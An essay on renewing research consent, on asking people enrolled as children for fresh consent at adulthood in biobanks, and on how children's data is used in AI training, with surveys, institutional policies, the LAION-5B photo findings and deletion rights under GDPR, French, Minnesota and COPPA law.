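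The best argument for treating silence as consent is that leaving out people who don't reply can mislead researchers about everyone like them. In Australian primary schools, *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight* found that opt-in consent made childhood obesity look rarer than it was, because healthier children were more likely to take part. de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of health data and found that people who opted in tended to have more education and higher incomes. There may also be a moral duty to help medical research, since everyone benefits from it. Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2012), in *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks*, discuss this argument and note the reply that people already contribute through taxes. It's even harder to see why people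 would have a duty to help a company improve its chatbot.

The default for people who don't reply matters more when consent is renewed repeatedly. At the Dutch hospital's rates, three rounds would leave about 28% of the original group if silence means no ($0.653^3$) and about 78% if it means yes ($0.921^3$). The real difference would probably be smaller, because people who have answered once are more likely to answer again. But replies become rarer with time. At a biobank run by the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, 80% of participants agreed to a follow-up study when asked within a year of their first consent, compared with 53% when asked after more than three years (Hathcock, Kirt and colleagues, 2020, *Characteristics Associated With Recruitment and Re-contact in Mayo Clinic Biobank*). Differences between the follow-up studies may explain part of that drop.

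In an example that Edward takes from the philosopher A. John Simmons, a chairman makes an announcement that all the board members know about, and nobody objects. Their silence can count as consent if, among other things, they have a reasonable time and an easy way to object. The 678 people whom the Detroit team couldn't find didn't know about the request, so any justification for using their data had to be something other than their consent. The 252 who said yes on the telephone are a much closer case, although Cote and colleagues suspect that some of them were refusing politely.

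European law is stricter than Simmons because the GDPR never treats silence as consent. A company that relies on consent and wants to keep using data when people don't reply would therefore have to ask for a long consent period at the start and send reminders instead of renewal requests.

### Rules between yes and no

Minnesota Statutes' *Disclosure of Health Records for External Research* (2023) lets a hospital treat a patient as having authorised the release of her records to outside researchers if it has written to her at least twice and 60 days have passed since the second letter without an objection. The letters must go to her last known address, with a prepaid return envelope and a conspicuous notice that her records may be released unless she objects. The authorisation never expires, though she can revoke it. A patient who has moved may never see the letters, but the hospital can still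 count her silence as authorisation. Under this rule, that would have happened to many of the people the Detroit team couldn't find.

A better rule would not count an attempt if the letter comes back or the email bounces, because the person hasn't been asked. Using two channels and trying a second time also help. At the Dutch hospital, each of two extra reminders raised the response rate by at least three percentage points, though calls to the help desk rose from about 50 a day to 300.

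Researchers can also treat silence as permission to ask in person, but not as permission to use the data. *A randomised controlled trial comparing opt-in and opt-out home visits* tested this on young people who had lost touch with a British study that had followed them since birth. When fieldworkers visited only those who had opted in to a visit, 3 of 150 agreed to continue, compared with 24 of 150 when they visited everyone who hadn't opted out. Visits are themselves intrusive, so this approach suits a health study better than an app company.

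Suspension gives people more time to answer. The company leaves their data out of new training runs but keeps the files for, say, a year, so that someone who was ill or lost the form can still agree. It then deletes the files of anyone who hasn't agreed. The files can leak during that year, and because the GDPR treats storage as a use of data, a company relying on consent would need the original agreement to cover the extra year.

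The most common alternative, according to Wallace and colleagues, is to let an ethics committee or similar body decide whether a new use needs fresh consent. Sometimes a journal decides. The editors of *PLOS Genetics* did not require 23andMe, a consumer genetics company, to ask 3,000 research participants again, because contacting them would be difficult. Instead, they asked the company to change its consent process for the future. Their reason is odd, because the company had presumably sold those people its tests online and so had a way to contact them.

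For commercial training on adults' data, it seems about right to suspend use of the data after two delivered requests go unanswered, and then to delete it. The company can often replace the data, and people who stay silent have no particular reason to support its product. For low-risk public research, it may be fair to keep using the data without a reply once a letter has clearly arrived. Giesbertz and colleagues would accept an opt-out for leftover tissue only if patients know about it, get adequate information and have a real chance to object. They would still require people to opt in for riskier or more controversial research.

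### Account holders and strangers

An AI company can reach its active users more easily than a biobank can reach its donors. Suppose a woman agrees in March 2027 that a chatbot company may train on her conversations for two years. In early 2029 the company can ask her again when she logs in, with "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size. If she closes the window without answering, it can ask again the next week, although too many prompts would bring back consent fatigue. It shouldn't block her from using the chatbot until she agrees, because then her consent wouldn't be freely given.

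People who have stopped using the service are harder to reach. About 15,000 of the patients who hadn't answered the Dutch hospital didn't use its online portal, and the hospital couldn't afford to post them paper forms. A company might have only an old email address for a former user. If it hears nothing, it should suspend its use of that person's data and then delete the data.

The reading-tutor company should also check who has dropped out. In the Dutch figures, 18% of patients born in the Netherlands didn't answer, compared with 43% of those born in Syria. The company could fill such a gap by translating the request, telephoning some families, or paying new ones to record, without using recordings from families who didn't answer.

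People whose photographs or blog posts a developer has scraped from the web are like the 678 in Detroit, except that the developer never had their addresses. If the developer treats silence as refusal, it has to drop nearly all the scraped personal data, and if it treats silence as consent, the renewal is a formality. Asking again can't work for these people, so a developer that uses their data needs a justification other than consent.

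### The records a renewal needs

A company has to find a consent before it can renew it. *Documenting participant Consent in archival records* describes a cancer biobank whose staff had to compare paper files with electronic records by hand. Before 2019, patients signed only one copy of the form, which sometimes ended up in their hospital chart, and staff ticked a box to record that a consent existed. Early forms didn't routinely include approval to contact people again, so the biobank planned to ask those who still came to its follow-up clinics.

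The chatbot company would need roughly the following records for the woman's consent:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | A code, which a separate file links to her email address |
| Data item | One conversation, with its own number and her code |
| Consent | The version of the form she saw, the date, the uses it covers and permission to contact her again |
| End | 4 March 2029, or earlier if the company sells the data |
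| Renewal attempts | The date and channel of each request, whether it arrived and what she answered |
| Copies and uses | The datasets that include the conversation, the training runs that read it and anyone else who received it |

Before each training run, software would compare each item's consent end date with the planned start date and leave out items whose consent had expired. This is an ordinary database query, as long as nobody removed the codes when preparing the dataset.

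The most common machine-readable permission signal on the web, the robots.txt file, tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit but has no field for when a permission ends. The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for machine-readable permissions, can give a permission an end date. The Data Use Ontology, a set of codes that genetic databases attach to their datasets, includes a code for a time limit on use. These time limits would help only if they stayed attached to every copy of the data and each developer's software checked them. On a website, the owner normally sets the signal, and the people in the site's photographs may not know about it.

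### Whether keeping contact details is worth the risk

Keeping these records creates another privacy risk. Stolen conversations might be hard to connect to anyone on their own, but a thief who also had the table above could match each one to an email address. Even a contact list alone can be revealing, since a list of people who gave recordings to a project on stammering shows who stammers. Tracing people who have moved is more intrusive. The Detroit team used names and, where it had them, social security numbers to check a cancer registry for deaths, and looked up addresses through a service based on people's credit applications.

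For account holders the added risk is fairly small, because the company already has their email addresses. It adds a link between the person and a training item, and can keep that link in a separate file under someone else's control, much as UK Biobank keeps the key to its participants' codes. It can also delete the contact details it kept for renewal once the consent has ended and the data is gone. People who don't want to leave an address could get a random code and look up their renewal date on a public page. Many would forget to look, so with this method the company would have to treat silence as refusal.

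The objection is decisive for scraped data, because identifying everyone in it would be worse than most of the harms that renewing consent would prevent. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying information merely to comply with it. When researchers can't locate former participants, Trinidad and colleagues recommend describing and justifying the research in places where those people or their families might see it, such as local media, and inviting comments. A developer could do the same, and could also set an end date for the whole collection. If it deleted its copy every two years and collected the pages again, the new copy would at least leave out whatever people had taken down in the meantime, and the developer wouldn't need to know who they were.

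## Whether a child's data needs fresh consent at adulthood

The people in Detroit who never returned the new form had at least signed the original, but the reading tutor's former pupil will turn 18 in 2035 without having consented to anything, because a parent made the decision in 2026. Biobanks face the same problem with samples from children. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) cites a 2013 survey in which more than 200 American biobanks held samples from minors.

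### Permission, assent and consent

Researchers who want to enrol a child ask a parent for permission and, if the child is old enough, also ask for the child's own agreement, called assent. In the United States, an ethics board decides whether the children in a study are capable of assent based on their age, maturity and psychological state. Kasperbauer and Halverson put the minimum age for assent at about five. A child's refusal often carries more weight than the child's agreement. The Belmont Report of 1979, the basis for the American rules, treated a child's objection as decisive, with exceptions such as research that offered the only available treatment.

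In *Paediatric biobanking for health*, Casati, Ellul and colleagues (2022) argue that an older child's assent can meet all the ethical requirements of consent, but the law still requires a parent's authorisation until the child comes of age.

Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016), in *When Children Become Adults*, consider "re-consent" a misnomer for a consent request made at adulthood, since the child never consented. The US Office for Human Research Protections takes a similar view in guidance quoted by Hartsock, Schwartz and colleagues in *Anticipatory Waivers of Consent for Pediatric Biobanking*. The office states that a parent's permission and a child's assent are "not equivalent to legally effective informed consent" from the adult.

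### The right to an open future

Giesbertz and colleagues base much of their case for asking on the right to an open future, an idea from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child can use them. A baby of two months can't walk along a pavement, for example, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate the right to do so in advance. For a biobank, the argument goes roughly like this:

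1. An adult has the right to decide whether researchers use her samples and data.
2. A child can't exercise that right yet, so others must keep it open for her and avoid unnecessary decisions that she can't reverse later.
3. If a biobank goes on using her sample after she has grown up and never tells her, she can't reverse her parents' decision, because she doesn't know about it.
4. The biobank can usually prevent this by contacting her.
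5. So it should contact her when she reaches adulthood and let her decide.

Giesbertz and colleagues argue that an adult can have such a right over a coded blood sample, even though the researchers who study it never touch her. Most biobanks, they say, keep samples linked to the people they came from, because samples are more useful with health information attached. A study may also conflict with her values even if it does her no harm.

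The right to an open future supports a duty to ask her, but it doesn't by itself support a duty to destroy the sample if she doesn't answer. Suppose she receives a letter explaining what the biobank holds and doesn't reply. The biobank has kept the decision open, and she has chosen not to make it, at least for now.

The open-future argument also counts more strongly against some uses than others. A biobank can destroy a stored sample at any time, but it can't recall genetic data that outside laboratories have copied. BioEd Online reported that David Gurwitz, who directed an Israeli collection of genetic samples, and several colleagues therefore proposed that biobanks study children's samples in their own laboratories and not send them out until the donors consent as adults. In the reading-tutor case, the closest parallel is the open release of the weights in 2028, which a request in 2035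 can't undo. If the weights could reveal something about the child or imitate the child's voice, the argument suggests that the parent shouldn't have been able to agree to the release.

Giesbertz and colleagues also mention reasons that have less to do with rights. A study may turn up genetic findings that the person would want to know about, or would prefer not to know. Asking can also widen what researchers may do, because some ethicists think a biobank needs the donor's own consent, not just a parent's, before it publishes her whole genome. But contact costs money, and some people have moved or died. Someone who had cancer as a child may find a letter about it distressing, although other survivors may be eager to help.

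### Four policies for contacting former child donors

Giesbertz and colleagues compare four policies:

| Policy | What the biobank does when the child grows up | If she doesn't answer or staff can't find her |
|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out | Doesn't contact her, but lets her withdraw if she asks | It goes on using her samples and data |
| Thick opt-out | Contacts her and gives her the chance to withdraw | It goes on using them |
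| Best-effort opt-in | Contacts her and asks for consent | It goes on using them |
| Strict opt-in | Contacts her and asks for consent | It destroys them |

Giesbertz and colleagues recommend thick opt-out as the default. It has to meet the same conditions they set for an opt-out with patients' leftover tissue, and staff must record and act on any objection. Thin opt-out gives the grown child a right she is unlikely to use, since she may not know that the biobank exists. The biobank could leave it to her parents to tell her, but Giesbertz and colleagues don't think it can hand over that responsibility completely, because the biobank is using her sample. They would allow thin opt-out only in exceptional cases, for example when the research is very valuable and contact isn't feasible, and an independent committee should judge whether a case qualifies.

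Giesbertz and colleagues point out that best-effort opt-in doesn't solve the main problem with an opt-out, because the biobank still uses the samples of people who never said yes. It may look more respectful than thick opt-out because the biobank asks people to agree. They also find it confusing to have a collection in which some people have agreed and others haven't replied. That objection seems fairly weak, since a biobank that knows who agreed could limit its more controversial studies to those people, and it wouldn't have that information under thick opt-out.

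Strict opt-in protects people best, but it excludes those who don't mind the research and don't bother to fill in a form. Giesbertz and colleagues consider strict opt-in disproportionate for most research on stored tissue. They think it may be appropriate when the risks are higher, such as when a biobank produces a lot of identifiable genetic data or studies a small group with unusual characteristics. It may also suit research that is more likely to conflict with people's values, such as creating chimeras (organisms with cells from more than one species), and research involving commercial interests.

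The right age to ask for fresh consent depends partly on the research. The obvious candidates are 16, 18 and 21, when people already gain new legal powers in various countries. A 16-year-old may understand a study of immune cells in a blood sample but have more trouble with extensive genetic research and the rules for returning its results.

### Whether a parent's permission is enough

In 2018 Benjamin Berkman, Dana Howard and David Wendler published a paper in *Pediatrics* that rejected what they called a near-consensus in favour of asking for fresh consent at adulthood. In *Does Use of Biospecimens From Children Require Reconsent When They Are Adults?*, Evans describes their argument and interviews Berkman, who worked on the ethics of genetics at the US National Institutes of Health.

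They start from the authority parents already have. Parents make financial decisions that affect their children's future money, and they can donate stem cells from a newborn's umbilical cord. In their view, if such decisions can bind a child into adulthood, so can a parent's permission to store and study a sample. Berkman adds that researchers should make this very clear to parents when asking for permission. The paper also says it is odd for someone who gave a single sample to remain a research subject indefinitely.

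The three would still require consent at 18 if researchers needed to interact with the person, or if a later study posed more than minimal risk. Berkman thinks research on a stored sample almost never poses that much risk, even if it includes genetic analysis. Berkman's exceptions are studies that people might object to on moral grounds, such as cloning or experiments with eggs and sperm that could produce human embryos.

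The examples show that parents can make decisions with lasting effects, but not that they keep their authority once the child has grown up. Once a hospital has transplanted the stem cells, the grown child has nothing left to decide, whereas a biobank can use a stored sample in a new study every year. A closer comparison might be a parent who lets a photographer hang a portrait of a four-year-old in the shop window. At 20, the woman in the portrait can surely tell the photographer to take it down. It is much less obvious that the photographer has to find her and ask whether it may stay, and Berkman, Howard and Wendler deny this kind of duty. But she can see the portrait when she walks past the shop. If it were in an album that the photographer showed only to customers, somebody would have to tell her about it before she could object, which is a reason for thick opt-out, though not for the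 strict kind.

Berkman and colleagues also argue, as Kasperbauer and Halverson report, that if the point of asking for consent at 18 is to promote autonomy, biobanks should presumably ask again at several later stages of life. Berkman and colleagues acknowledge that this would heavily burden research, which suggests that preserving autonomy can't be the only thing that matters.

A simple reason for biobanks to ask people enrolled as children for consent at 18 is that they have never made the decision themselves. One request is enough to fix that. If a woman says yes at 18, she has her own consent on record, and whether it has become too old by the time she is 40 is the same question as for anyone who joined as an adult. The fact that young people's values change is a weaker reason to ask at 18, because a woman of 40 may also disagree with what she thought at 25.

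Some people would accept that biobanks should keep going back to participants. Wallace and colleagues argue for "responsive autonomy", which goes beyond one-time consent and relies on more communication between researchers and participants. A yearly newsletter with a withdrawal link would partly provide this, and it would cost much less than collecting new signatures from everyone every decade.

### Asking when it is practicable

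Brothers and Wilfond (2018) answered Berkman and colleagues in the same issue of the journal with *Research Consent at the Age of Majority*. They think there are important reasons to ask for consent at 18, but that researchers must balance these against scientific priorities. Asking is therefore "preferable but not obligatory", as their subtitle puts it. Brothers, a paediatrician, told Evans that there is "really no excuse" for not asking people who are still taking part in a study when they grow up. Asking may not be practical for a large biobank with thousands of samples and old addresses.

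Their position closely matches the American rules. In 2015 the US government proposed changes that, according to Kasperbauer and Halverson, would have required biobanks to get consent from child donors once they became adults and to destroy the samples of anyone who didn't give it. The government dropped the idea, largely because of the expected damage to research. The current rules require the adult's consent for continued research on identifiable samples, but an ethics board can waive it if the research poses no more than minimal risk, both the waiver and identifiable samples are needed to make the research practicable, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also give participants further information afterwards where appropriate.

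Brothers and Wilfond want boards to grant such waivers more often. Their other option is to remove identifying details, which takes the samples out of the rules on human research.

Rules in some other countries make similar compromises. *Assent, parental consent and reconsent for health research in Africa* reports that South Africa and Algeria require researchers to approach participants around their 18th birthday, but may not require it if the study is no longer recruiting or interacting with them. *Ethical and deontological aspects of pediatric biobanks* reports that Italy's data protection authority expects researchers to try to get new consent unless this would take disproportionate effort or seriously compromise the research.

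It is hard to decide what counts as impracticable under any of these exceptions, and Kasperbauer and Halverson note that there is little guidance. A biobank that never recorded addresses can truthfully tell its ethics board that it can't find anyone, so a lenient rule rewards biobanks for losing touch. A board could avoid this by granting waivers for old collections but expecting biobanks to plan for contact when they start new ones. Removing people's details can also prevent them from withdrawing their samples. If someone learns at 25 that a biobank has her sample, staff may no longer be able to tell which one is hers.

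### Waivers for children who were old enough to understand

Hartsock and colleagues would let an ethics board grant the waiver when it first approves the study, years before anyone turns 18. They call this an anticipatory waiver and attach several conditions. The child must be at least 12 and must show an adequate understanding of the decision during the consent discussion. Researchers must tell the child and the parents that the sample may be used in future studies nobody has planned, including some in which the researchers know whose sample it is. They must also explain how the participant can opt out on reaching adulthood. Then, when the participant becomes an adult, they must try at least three times to get consent, using the last known address. If they can't find the participant, the research goes ahead.

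In practice this is close to best-effort opt-in, with a minimum age and advance approval from a board. Kasperbauer and Halverson interpret the proposal as requiring affirmative consent at adulthood from people who enrolled before age 12.

The age limit comes from research on how well young people make such decisions. McGregor and Ott tested whether people aged 12 to 24 could understand information about joining a biobank, appreciate what it meant for them, reason about it and express a choice. According to Kasperbauer and Halverson, overall capacity did not differ significantly by age once McGregor and Ott had allowed for health literacy and family affluence. McGregor and Ott concluded that researchers don't need to ask teenage participants again at 18. Hartsock and colleagues cite another study in which some children had this capacity at 9.6 years and most children probably had it by 12.

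These results are a good reason to take a 14-year-old's assent seriously, but they measure only whether teenagers can decide well, and a 14-year-old also has to decide in front of a parent. Studies of consent discussions for genetic research have found that parents do most of the talking and that teenagers ask mainly about trivial practical matters. Hartsock and colleagues call this kind of vulnerability "juridic", after the philosopher Kenneth Kipnis. Children are open to exploitation because other people have formal authority over them, however capable they are. One remedy they describe is to return the decision to the child once that authority has ended, which supports asking at 18.

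The proposal includes an attempt to ask for fresh consent, so the waiver matters mainly when that attempt fails. If researchers can't find someone, an agreement she understood at 14 is a better basis for continuing than a form her mother signed when she was a baby.

### What former child donors and teenagers want

Several surveys have asked people whether they would want a say as adults. In the largest, Aaron Goldenberg and colleagues telephoned 1,186 patients of five American medical centres and asked them to imagine that their parents had let researchers keep a blood sample from their infancy. Accounts of the results differ, and the most detailed is in Relias Media's *When child donors grow up, is further consent needed?* Kasperbauer and Halverson summarise a Canadian survey of teenagers by Kong and colleagues and an Australian one of adults who had given samples to a cancer biobank as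 children. In the United Kingdom, van der Velden, Lim and colleagues (2023) surveyed young people in the North East of England for *Biobanking and consenting to research*, and Kearsley-Fleet, Leslie and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults who had developed arthritis as children for *Opinions on contributing data to research studies*.

| Who answered | Thought researchers should ask them | Continued use without their own consent |
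|---|---|---|
| 1,186 adult patients in the US | 46% | 26% found it unacceptable |
| 211 teenagers in British Columbia | 55% called it important or very important | 54% accepted it if researchers had tried to get consent and failed |
| 30 former child donors in Australia | 60% | No figure |
| 102 young people in England | 76.5% | No figure |
| 57 adults in the UK with childhood arthritis | 45% | 50% accepted it |

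Kasperbauer and Halverson describe 54% of the American patients as "explicitly opposed" to asking again, which overstates the result. The question was whether researchers should have to get permission, and someone who answers no may still be happy to be asked. Hartsock and colleagues give a figure of 50% instead of 55% for the Canadian teenagers.

Most people who want to be asked for fresh consent would probably give it. Of the 543 American patients who wanted to be asked, 522 thought they might agree, but only 228 of those 522 would let researchers use their sample if they couldn't be reached. In Australia, all the participants let the biobank keep their samples, even though most had forgotten donating. In the arthritis survey, 95% would consider contributing as adults to the same study.

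Goldenberg concludes from this that people want control over their samples and don't particularly want to stop research, although one could instead conclude that asking is a waste of money. In a 16-country study that Kasperbauer and Halverson describe, young people with rare diseases gave a similar reason for wanting to be asked as adults. They believed that they had entered an agreement with the biobank when they gave their assent, and that the biobank would break it by not asking them. Their reaction suggests that assent can strengthen the case for asking later, although McGregor and Ott treat assent as a reason not to ask.

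In American interviews with 15- to 17-year-olds, most participants supported asking for consent at adulthood, particularly from those who had assented between the ages of eight and 12. They thought that such children might not have understood the research, might have forgotten about it or might have disagreed with their parents. Only half wanted a biobank to discard the samples of people it couldn't reach to ask for consent.

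The British surveys are small and probably not very representative. About two thirds of the young people surveyed in England were female, and a similar share were aged 16 to 18. The survey reached them through their schools and a youth group for health research, and 72% had never heard of biobanking. Most thought 16 to 18 was the right age to ask, though suggestions ranged from seven to 21. All of them wanted children to take part in the decision. One wrote that "a child's no should be able to override a parents' yes", but that a child's yes should still need the parents' agreement.

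In the UK, researchers who follow children with arthritis through their hospital records must stop when a child turns 16 unless the young person consents. Kearsley-Fleet and colleagues want to replace this request for consent with a chance to opt out. By 16, many have moved house or changed hospital, and some suspect that a letter about their data is a scam. Those who remain in the study tend to have severe disease and attend well-resourced hospitals, so the researchers can't tell families much about how often arthritis returns after a childhood remission, one of the questions families ask most.

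This is a strong argument for a study of that kind. The survey only partly supports it, because 45% of respondents didn't want access to continue without their explicit consent. Kearsley-Fleet and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this and suspect that some people thought the question meant nobody had ever consented. They may be right, but several respondents explained that they wanted autonomy or wanted to know what was happening to their data. A thick opt-out would give them that information and might satisfy some of those who wanted autonomy.

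### What biobanks do when a child turns 18

Biobanks have adopted very different rules. Kasperbauer and Halverson describe those at Boston Children's Hospital, at Vanderbilt University's BioVU biobank, and at the hospitals in eMERGE, an American research network that returned genetic test results to patients:

| Biobank | When the participant turns 18 | If she doesn't answer or staff can't reach her |
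|---|---|---|
| Boston Children's Hospital | Staff ask for her consent | They allow no new research with her samples and data |
| Most eMERGE sites with children's samples | Staff try to contact her | They keep the sample but remove the details that identify her |
| One eMERGE site | Staff try to contact her | They do what she chose as a teenager, or discard the sample if she was under 13 when she joined |
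| BioVU | She may withdraw | It keeps the sample indefinitely |

Boston's rule is close to strict opt-in, although it doesn't affect samples and data that researchers have already received. The initial consent process is fairly careful. According to *Development of the Precision Link Biobank at Boston Children’s Hospital*, a guardian signs the consent form, and patients aged 13 to 17 also sign it after discussing it with staff.

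BioVU began as an opt-out biobank for leftover samples. *Adding kids to the mix* (2011) explains that patients signed a form acknowledging the research and could tick a box to stay out of it. BioVU now asks for consent before it enrols anyone, but it still keeps children's samples unless a parent or the grown child withdraws. By 2012 it had more than 16,000 children's samples. Unless BioVU tells these people when they turn 18 that they can withdraw, the opt-out is weak, because those enrolled as babies may never learn that they have a choice.

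The eMERGE site that lets teenagers decide in advance has probably found the best way to deal with participants who don't respond later. Participants aged 13 to 17 tick a box to show whether the biobank should keep or destroy their samples if it can't find them, so it doesn't have to guess their wishes. A participant's choice at 13 may not match what she would want at 18, but she made it herself, and it takes effect only if attempts to contact her fail.

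Some ethics boards have been stricter than the rules require. Brothers told Evans about one biobank whose board made it destroy children's samples when the children turned 18 and did not let staff ask for consent first. Brothers attributed this to boards' fear of breaking federal rules. The policy has no obvious beneficiary, since it takes the decision away from the young adult as completely as BioVU's silence does.

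Little has been published on what happens when a study applies strict opt-in to real participants. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* reports one small case from a registry of children treated with proton radiotherapy. By December 2016, 28 participants at Massachusetts General Hospital had turned 18. Staff had to try three times to get their consent and remove anyone who didn't respond. Six agreed, two declined and 20 didn't reply, so the registry lost 22 of the 28. The hospital's ethics board then changed the rule so that people who don't reply stay in the registry.

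A loss of 79% is worse than in Detroit, where researchers tried to find people after as long as ten years. The number of participants is far too small for a general estimate, but young adults seem hard to reach. They often change address, doctor and telephone number at about the age when a biobank first needs to ask for their consent. The surveys on willingness can't measure this difficulty because they include only people who answered.

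### The reading tutor's former pupil

Most of the arguments against strict opt-in are much weaker for the reading-tutor company. Its recordings come from a nine-year-old, who would have been too young for an anticipatory waiver. The recordings serve a commercial product, and commercial interests are one reason Giesbertz and colleagues would consider the strict policy. The company can also replace most of its recordings, whereas the arthritis researchers can't replace a patient they have followed since she was four. So the company should ask the former pupil in 2035 whether it may keep using the recordings, and delete them if it gets no answer.

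If the company has only the parent's email address, it could ask the parent to pass the request on, but the parent's consent wouldn't count, and some parents will forget or decide the request isn't worth mentioning. It would be better to ask the family, while they still use the app, for an address where the company may contact the child from the age of 16.

The company also shouldn't wait until 2035 to consult the child. When it trains the successor in 2029, the child will be 12, the youngest age in McGregor and Ott's study. The company could explain in a few sentences how it wants to use the old recordings and ask both the child and the parent for permission. If either says no, it should leave the recordings out. That would follow the rule the young respondent in England suggested and give the child a say before the new model exists.

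If the former pupil refuses consent in 2035, the effect on the recordings is the same as when an adult withdraws, but the company has a weaker defense of its existing models because it relied on a parent's agreement rather than the pupil's own. The training in 2027 wasn't wrong if the parent had the authority to decide and knew what the company planned. Still, the company has a stronger reason than it would with an adult to test the models it still runs before it deletes the recordings.

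## How children's data in AI training is handled now

The reading-tutor company can try to ask its former pupil, because it knows whose voice it recorded. Many other developers train on children's data without knowing who the children are.

Children supply some of this data themselves. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, had more than 21 million US accounts when it tried to sell its platform in late 2026. Over 2.1 million of them were registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The real number may be higher, since children can give a false age. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company's own documentation describes training on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney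 general alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13.

Companies can also collect children's data through school software, which parents may not have chosen. If a teacher sets up the reading tutor for a whole class, the company may never get an address for any of the families. The US Federal Trade Commission proposed rules on when a school could give permission in place of parents, but left them out of its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to student privacy rules. Older guidance therefore still applies.

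Parents, relatives and schools also post pictures of children online, and developers collect them along with everything else on the web.

### The children in LAION-5B

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. The dataset, managed by the German nonprofit LAION, consists of links to 5.85 billion images with their captions. Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials*, reported that at least 170 of the links led to photos and personal details of Brazilian children. In July, Human Rights Watch reported finding another 190 photos, of Australian children. One showed two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool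 in Perth, details that did not seem to appear anywhere else on the internet.

The researchers looked at fewer than 5,850 items, under 0.0001% of the dataset, so it must have contained many more such photos. But their count can't be scaled up to a reliable total, because they were presumably looking for children from particular countries rather than sampling at random.

Scripps News reported that some photos came from personal blogs, school posts and photographers hired by families. Some dated from the mid-1990s, according to PetaPixel's *Brazilian Children's Photos and Personal Details Found in AI Training Data Set* (2024), so the children in those pictures are now around 30 or older. They were already adults when LAION assembled the dataset, and nobody asked for their consent either.

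LAION confirmed the Brazilian finding on 1 June 2024 and promised to remove the photos. It denied that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim, and argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet. Human Rights Watch told a United Nations committee that, as of 16 August, LAION had not confirmed the removal. On 3 September, Human Rights Watch announced that LAION had removed some of the children's photos.

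LAION's denial was too strong, since researchers had already extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION data. Its advice to take pictures down is sensible because it keeps future crawlers from collecting them. But a four-year-old can't follow that advice, and the parents may not control a preschool's page. Removing links from the dataset also doesn't change older copies of it or models already trained on it.

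Human Rights Watch was also worried about children who were never in the dataset, because training on real children's photos helps a model produce realistic fakes of those children too. Deleting one boy's picture hardly changes this, which is a reason to keep such photos out of training in the first place.

### What the law gives a grown child

Several laws let people have data from childhood deleted, but they differ in who can ask and who has to act:

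| Law | In force | Who can ask | Who has to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17(1)(f) | May 2018 | The person, as a child or an adult | A company that collected the data through an online service offered to children |
| French data protection law | October 2016 | Someone who was a minor at the time | An online service that collected the data |
| COPPA, the US children's privacy rule | Amended version in June 2025, with most new duties binding from 22 April 2026 | A parent of a child under 13 | A commercial website or app |
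| Minnesota's law on online content | July 2025 | A minor aged 13 or over, or an adult who was a minor at the time | Whoever posted the content or controls the account |

None of these texts mentions trained models.

The GDPR comes closest to giving the reading tutor's former pupil a say. Under Recital 65, the right to erasure is particularly relevant when someone consented as a child without fully understanding the risks, and the person can still use it as an adult. When someone withdraws consent under the ordinary rule, a company can keep the data if it has another legal ground. Article 17(1)(f) doesn't allow this, although the general exceptions to erasure still apply.

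When people turn 18, the company doesn't have to tell them they have this right, so in practice it works much like a biobank's thin opt-out. The right also may not cover data that a company took under legitimate interest, because Article 17(1)(f) refers to the GDPR's rule on children's consent. It doesn't seem to cover a photo that a mother posted of her child on her own account, because the service wasn't offered to the child. The child would have to rely on a general ground for erasure, such as objecting to the use.

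France goes a little further. Online services must erase data they collected from a minor as soon as possible after a request, according to the rule quoted in a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. If a service has passed the data to another company, it must also take reasonable steps to tell that company about the request. Since April 2021, a child has been able to make such a request to a video platform without a parent's consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A 2024 law, which Dalloz Actualité (2024) reproduces, lets the data protection authority go to court if a company ignores a minor's request. It also lets a relative ask a judge for control of a child's image rights when the parents' posts seriously harm the child's dignity.

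Minnesota's law covers families who earn money from videos of their children. The Minnesota Legislature's *Compensation for Internet Content Creation* lets a 19-year-old make her father delete videos in which she appeared at six. The act that created it, *Chapter 103--H.F.No. 3488*, took effect on 1 July 2025. The law applies only to the creator and the child, so a developer that has already downloaded the videos can keep them. A lesser provision on records would be useful in AI training. Creators who regularly feature a minor in paid videos must keep certain records, including proof of the minor's age, until the minor turns 21, and must tell the minor that the records exist.

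COPPA gives people no rights as adults over data collected from them as children, because the rights to review and delete data belong to the parent and the rule defines a child as someone under 13. The eCFR's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before it collects a child's data, and again before it makes a material change in how it uses them. Giving the data to a third party requires separate consent unless the service can't work without sharing them. The Federal Trade Commission explains that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" never falls under that exception. If the tutor company wanted to send its recordings to an outside laboratory for training, it would have to ask the parent specifically about that. It wouldn't need separate consent to train its own models,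 but it would still have to tell parents about this use.

The amended rule also forbids companies to keep children's data indefinitely. They must publish their purpose for collecting the data, their business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. Bedoya (2025), then a member of the commission, noted that the commission had repeatedly sued companies that apparently never deleted children's data. A company may name product improvement as a purpose, but it would have to justify keeping a nine-year-old's recordings until the child is 18. An American version of the tutor company might well have to delete the recordings long before 2035.

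Deleting the files would probably satisfy COPPA's deletion requirement, even if a model had been trained on them. COPPA defines deletion as removing information so that nobody can retrieve it "in the normal course of business", so the model would be a problem only if it revealed a child's details in ordinary use.

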